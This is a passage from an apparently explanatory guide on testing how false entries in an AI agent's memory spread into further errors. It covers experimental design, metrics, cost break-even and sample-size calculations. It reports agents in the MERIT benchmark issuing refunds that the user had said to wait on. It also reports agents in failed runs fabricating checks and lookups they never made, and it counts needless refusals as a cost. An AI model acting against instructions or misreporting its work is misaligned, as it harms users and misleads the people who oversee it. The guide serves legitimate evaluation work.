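The team then runs every history with neither remedy, with labels only, with reconciliation only, and with both. Statisticians call this a factorial design. The model, the instructions, the search method and the ability to restore old entries stay the same throughout. Suppose the share of runs with at least one harmful action comes out like this:

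| | Without reconciliation | With reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 40% | 24% |
| With labels | 32% | 20% |

Labels alone cut the rate by 8 points and reconciliation alone by 16. If the two effects added up, together they would cut it by 24 points, but they cut it by 20. The overlap, or interaction, is 40 − 32 − 24 + 20 = 4 points. A team that compared only "neither" with "both" would learn that the combination works, but not that reconciliation alone provides most of the benefit.

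The four versions can share a history only up to the planted error. The shared recordings that Wang and colleagues used in FALLOUT made their comparison fair but kept the agent's mistakes from affecting later sessions. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the histories diverge. They prepared two versions of one reply that differed in only one claim, fed the true or the false version into the memory and into the simulated user's next question, and let each of the four conversations develop on its own. For the vending machine, the team would fix outside events, such as the weather and the suppliers' prices, and let everything that depends on the agent change.

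### Scoring actions against a hidden truth

The simulator should store the truth separately from the records that the agent can query. The team can then make a stock record wrong without changing the actual stock. Software compares the agent's payments, orders and messages with the truth after each decision.

Scoring actions also tests whether the agent realizes it needs to remember something. Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) point out in *DolphinBench* that the question "What messaging platform does the team use?" reveals which fact to look for, while an instruction to post an update in the team's channel doesn't. In one of their 600 tasks, the user asks for a small latte for pickup, and the agent has to remember which café she prefers when she is out early.

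Rathi and colleagues ran each task twice with the relevant history and twice without it. They kept only the tasks that the agent passed both times with the history and failed both times without it. A team testing planted errors can filter its tasks in a similar way. If the agent acts correctly even when its memory holds the false price and it has no way to check that price, the price doesn't matter to that task.

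A session can appear successful because an agent made the required change in an earlier one. In early runs of MERIT, agents issued refunds as soon as the user mentioned them, although the user had told them to wait. The later session then appeared to succeed without the agent doing anything. Mishra and Mishra therefore count a success only if the required change happens during the scored session.

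### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Survival | Days from planting until the agent can no longer retrieve an entry that states the error or relies on it |
| Copies | New entries that repeat the error or rest on it, written before the correction |
| Harmful actions | Actions that are wrong given the hidden truth, with the loss from each |
| Needless refusals | Sound actions that the agent declined or referred to a person |
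| Checks | Queries to outside records per decision, including those made for reconciliation |
| Tokens | Input and output, for writing the memory as well as for acting on it |
| Delay | The median time per decision, and the time for the slowest 5% |
| Human time | Minutes that people spend on counts, approvals and corrections |

Xiao and colleagues looked for the influence of a factual error in the memory, in ordinary replies, and in answers to a direct question about that fact. The influence usually faded as the conversation went on, but it sometimes remained in memory after it had disappeared from the replies. Correcting the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining effect, correcting the user's questions removed 27.5%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. They used small models with 7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to stronger ones.

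If a run ends before anything corrects the error, the team should record that the error lasted "at least 25 days". Dropping such runs would make a weak remedy look fast, because only the quick corrections would count.

Counting copies takes more care. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, distinguish reusing a faulty entry from reproducing it in a new one. A stored rule can lead an agent to act badly, and a model that later draws lessons from the record of those actions may write the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. They therefore count separately how often a faulty entry reaches the prompt, how often the model writes a new one, and how often the store accepts it. For the vending machine, these counts would show whether a remedy kept the false price out of the prompt or only stopped the agent from writing it again.

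The number of copies also gives a simple measure of compounding. If each false entry leads on average to m further ones before correction, one error produces in total:

1 + m + m² + m³ + …

When m, the average number of copies each false entry produces, is below 1, one false entry leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − m), counting itself. That is five entries when m is 0.8 and two when m is 0.5. If m is 1 or more, the expected total keeps growing for as long as the agent runs. The formula assumes that every false entry is equally likely to spread, which is rarely true, but the team can still estimate m from a test and see whether a remedy lowers it.

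A remedy can also avoid harm by making the agent do less. When Wang and colleagues limited the agent to about one check for every two objects, it held back 44% of the sound objects without a memory and one of 279 with Tether.

### Why accuracy alone can miss compounding

Suppose two agents each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. One has ten unrelated false notes and corrects each the next day. The other has a note with a false price, which has led to nine more false notes and will lead to others. The two have the same accuracy on the day of the test, but the second will soon do much worse.

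The harm from an error also depends on what else the agent can read. In *MemDoctor*, distorted entries raised the failure rate by 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer, and by 68 points when nothing else did. At the end of the dialogues, 80% of the distorted entries were still in memory. A test on day 6, with the supplier's email still in the prompt, might therefore find little wrong with an agent that will fail on day 20.

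A lower success rate doesn't prove that errors in an agent's memory are causing more errors. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's agent, running on Llama-4-Scout, completed 20.0% of ScienceWorld tasks when it stored records of past attempts, and 7.2% when it also stored lessons drawn from them. With Gemma-4-31B, adding the lessons raised success from 51.7% to 56.3%. They found that earlier faulty lessons were associated with later ones, which is consistent with the earlier ones causing the later ones but could have other explanations.

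Some 2026 papers already cover more than accuracy. *MemoryArena* (2026) tests agents over linked sessions in which feedback from an agent's actions changes its memory, and the memory affects its next action. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) calls for measuring whether stored items stay faithful and free of contradictions as the environment changes.

### Beating a random mixture

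Any team can reduce harm by checking everything in a random share of cases and trusting memory in the rest. A remedy is useful only if it reduces harm more than this for the same amount of extra work.

In the FALLOUT test, the agent with plain facts made 1.08 checks per request, and 29.3% of all the objects it handled were failing ones that it published. With an empty memory, it made 4.05 checks and published none. With Tether, it made 2.54. To reach 2.54 by random mixing, the agent would check everything in a share w of requests, where:

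1.08 + w × (4.05 − 1.08) = 2.54

This gives w = 0.49. The agent would trust its memory in the other 51% of requests, so it would publish failing objects at 0.51 × 29.3%, or about 15%. The same calculation works for the other systems:

| Memory | Checks per request | Failing objects published | Random mixture with as many checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 2.01 | 22.7% | 20% |
| Tether | 2.54 | 0.5% | 15% |
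| Graphiti | 3.35 | 5.3% | 7% |
| A-Mem | 3.45 | 4.3% | 6% |

With Mem0, the agent did slightly worse than chance. A-Mem and Graphiti beat the mixture by only a point or two, which is hard to see from their low harm rates alone.

Checks are only part of the cost. For each request, A-Mem put 39,300 characters of memory into the prompt, and Tether put in 2,400. A full comparison would convert tokens, checks and human time into money before drawing the line between "trust memory" and "check everything".

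### When a remedy pays for itself

Suppose a remedy adds the following costs for every 1,000 decisions. The prices are invented and simple to replace.

| Extra item | Amount | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 3 million | $2 per million | $6 |
| Output tokens | 200,000 | $10 per million | $2 |
| Checks | 400 | $0.05 each | $20 |
| Human time | 1 hour | $30 an hour | $30 |
| Needless refusals | 8 | $1.50 of lost profit each | $12 |
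| **Total** | | | **$70** |

If harmful actions fall from 20 to 6 per 1,000 decisions, the remedy prevents 14 of them. It pays for itself when the average loss from a harmful action is more than:

$70 / 14 = $5

Tokens account for only $8 of the $70, so halving their price would lower the break-even loss by less than 30 cents. Development costs can matter more. If the team spends $7,000 on the remedy and the agent uses it for 100,000 decisions, development adds $70 per 1,000 decisions and doubles the break-even loss to $10.

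The result is also only as precise as the estimate of harm prevented. If the test shows only that the remedy prevents between 4 and 24 harmful actions per 1,000 decisions, the $5 figure could be anywhere from $2.92 to $17.50. A team that counts original errors instead of harmful actions should use the total loss from each error, including losses from its copies.

No company seems to have published what these remedies cost in a deployed agent, so the available figures come from benchmarks. Mishra and Mishra similarly divide the extra cost of a memory by the number of extra tasks completed. In their simplest customer support tasks, a session cost $0.00046 without memory and $0.00066 with a store of facts. The store raised success from zero to 100% on tasks that required a remembered fact, so it broke even if completing such a task was worth about $0.0002. Their tasks are short and impossible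 without memory, so this is close to the best case.

DolphinBench includes the cost of processing three simulated histories of about 500,000 tokens each. Its creators work for Mem0, which sells one of the tested products. The last column, calculated from their results, shows Mem0's added cost per additional task completed.

| Agent | With its built-in memory | With Mem0 | Cost per additional task |
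|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes with MiniMax M3 | 26.50%, $107.03 | 47.83%, $148.02 | $0.32 |
| Hermes with GPT-5.6-Luna | 65.67%, $61.48 | 70.67%, $96.21 | $1.16 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.33%, $1,132.75 | 32.33%, $1,830.57 | $19.38 |

The same product cost 60 times as much per additional task with one agent as with another. In the last row, Mem0 accounted for only $26.94 of the increase, and nearly all the rest came from the agent's model calls. A team that counted only the memory system's bill would miss most of the cost. The added processing doesn't always make tasks slower. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the median task took 37.69 seconds with Mem0 and 44.35 seconds without it.

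### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a fall in harmful runs from 40% to 20%. It accepts a 5% risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist, and wants 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. With independent runs, each version needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 79 runs

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. Detecting smaller effects takes far more runs. Measuring the 4-point overlap between labels and reconciliation in the earlier example would take about 3,900 runs per version, so most teams will only be able to learn whether each remedy helps.

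Runs that share a seed aren't independent. A seed is the number that sets a simulation's random choices, and in Chen and colleagues' closed loop it selected the invented company and the false figure. All five models tended to succeed or fail together on a given topic. The usual correction is the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per seed and ρ is the correlation between their results. With five models run on each seed and a correlation of 0.69, the design effect is about 3.75, so Chen and colleagues' 45 runs on nine seeds gave as precise an estimate of the average as 12 independent runs would have. They couldn't have found this with their first three seeds, where the choice of seed seemed to explain only 2% of the variation, compared with 69% with nine seeds.

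Pairing the runs, so that two versions of the memory use the same seeds, removes most of the problem. An unusually hard topic then affects both versions, and the difference between them varies much less. On 44 seeds, Chen and colleagues measured design effects of about 3.6 for pooled rates and 1.1 to 1.5 for paired differences.

| Kind of comparison | Design effect | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
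| Every run has its own seed | 1 | 79 |
| Both versions share seeds, and the team compares them in pairs | 1.3 | 102 |
| Each version has its own seeds, with five runs on each | 3.75 | 294 |

With five models per seed, 102 runs require 21 seeds and 294 require 59. New seeds are usually a better use of money than more models, unless the team wants to know whether the result holds across models. Even a weak correlation between runs matters when many of them share a starting point. In Chen and colleagues' test with real capitals, the correlation was only 0.077, but ten runs per fact gave a design effect of 1.69. To confirm one difference between groups of those runs, they would have needed 164 runs per group instead of 97.

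The margin of error has to reflect the same grouping. FALLOUT's 720 requests came from 60 simulated worlds, so Wang and colleagues drew 60 worlds at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between systems. They did this 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing individual requests instead would have made the interval too narrow.

### How such a test can mislead

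Agents' natural errors are often stranger than a price with one wrong digit, which is easy to plant and score. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the faults in 95 failed runs. About a quarter were fabrications, in which an agent claimed a fact it had never obtained or a lookup or check it had never made, or gave a tool a placeholder such as "path_to_local_copy" and the tool reported success. Misread or dropped observations made up another 11%. In 34 runs, a second, unrelated fault also contributed to the failure. The team should therefore take some planted errors from its own agent's logs, include entries such as "checked storage, 60 cans" when no check took place, and sometimes plant two errors at once.

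Testing with error-free authoritative records makes reconciliation look better than it is. Suppose 5 of an agent's 100 notes are wrong, and so are 10 of the 100 matching stock records. If the agent replaces every note with its matching record, it will end up with 10 wrong notes. In a simulation with perfect records, it would end up with none. The team can add errors to the simulated records at the rate it finds in its real ones.

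Using a language model to grade the results can hide real differences. Rathi and colleagues cite an audit in which one judge accepted about 63% of answers that were deliberately wrong but on topic. If that judge also accepted every right answer, it would give an agent with 70% accuracy a score of 89% and one with 80% accuracy a score of 93%, shrinking a 10-point gap to less than 4. The answer key can also be wrong, as an audit found for 6.4% of LoCoMo's questions. Code can check amounts, account numbers and recipients. For messages that need judgment, people should grade a sample without knowing which version of the memory produced each message.

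A test can also easily change more than the remedy. When Mishra and Mishra replaced hand-written extraction rules with a language model, success with the same kind of fact store fell from 100% to 40% on one set of IT tasks. If a team introduced labels along with a new extraction model, a drop that large could hide any effect of the labels. The wording of the prompt can also change a remedy's measured benefit. On a smaller version of FALLOUT, the agent with plain facts published 40.5% of the objects with an upstream failure when it had no instructions about using memory, 66.5% when told to reuse what memory had settled, and 89.5% when told to publish whatever memory showed as passing. With Tether, the rate stayed below 0.5% in all three cases, so its measured benefit more than doubled from the first case to the third.
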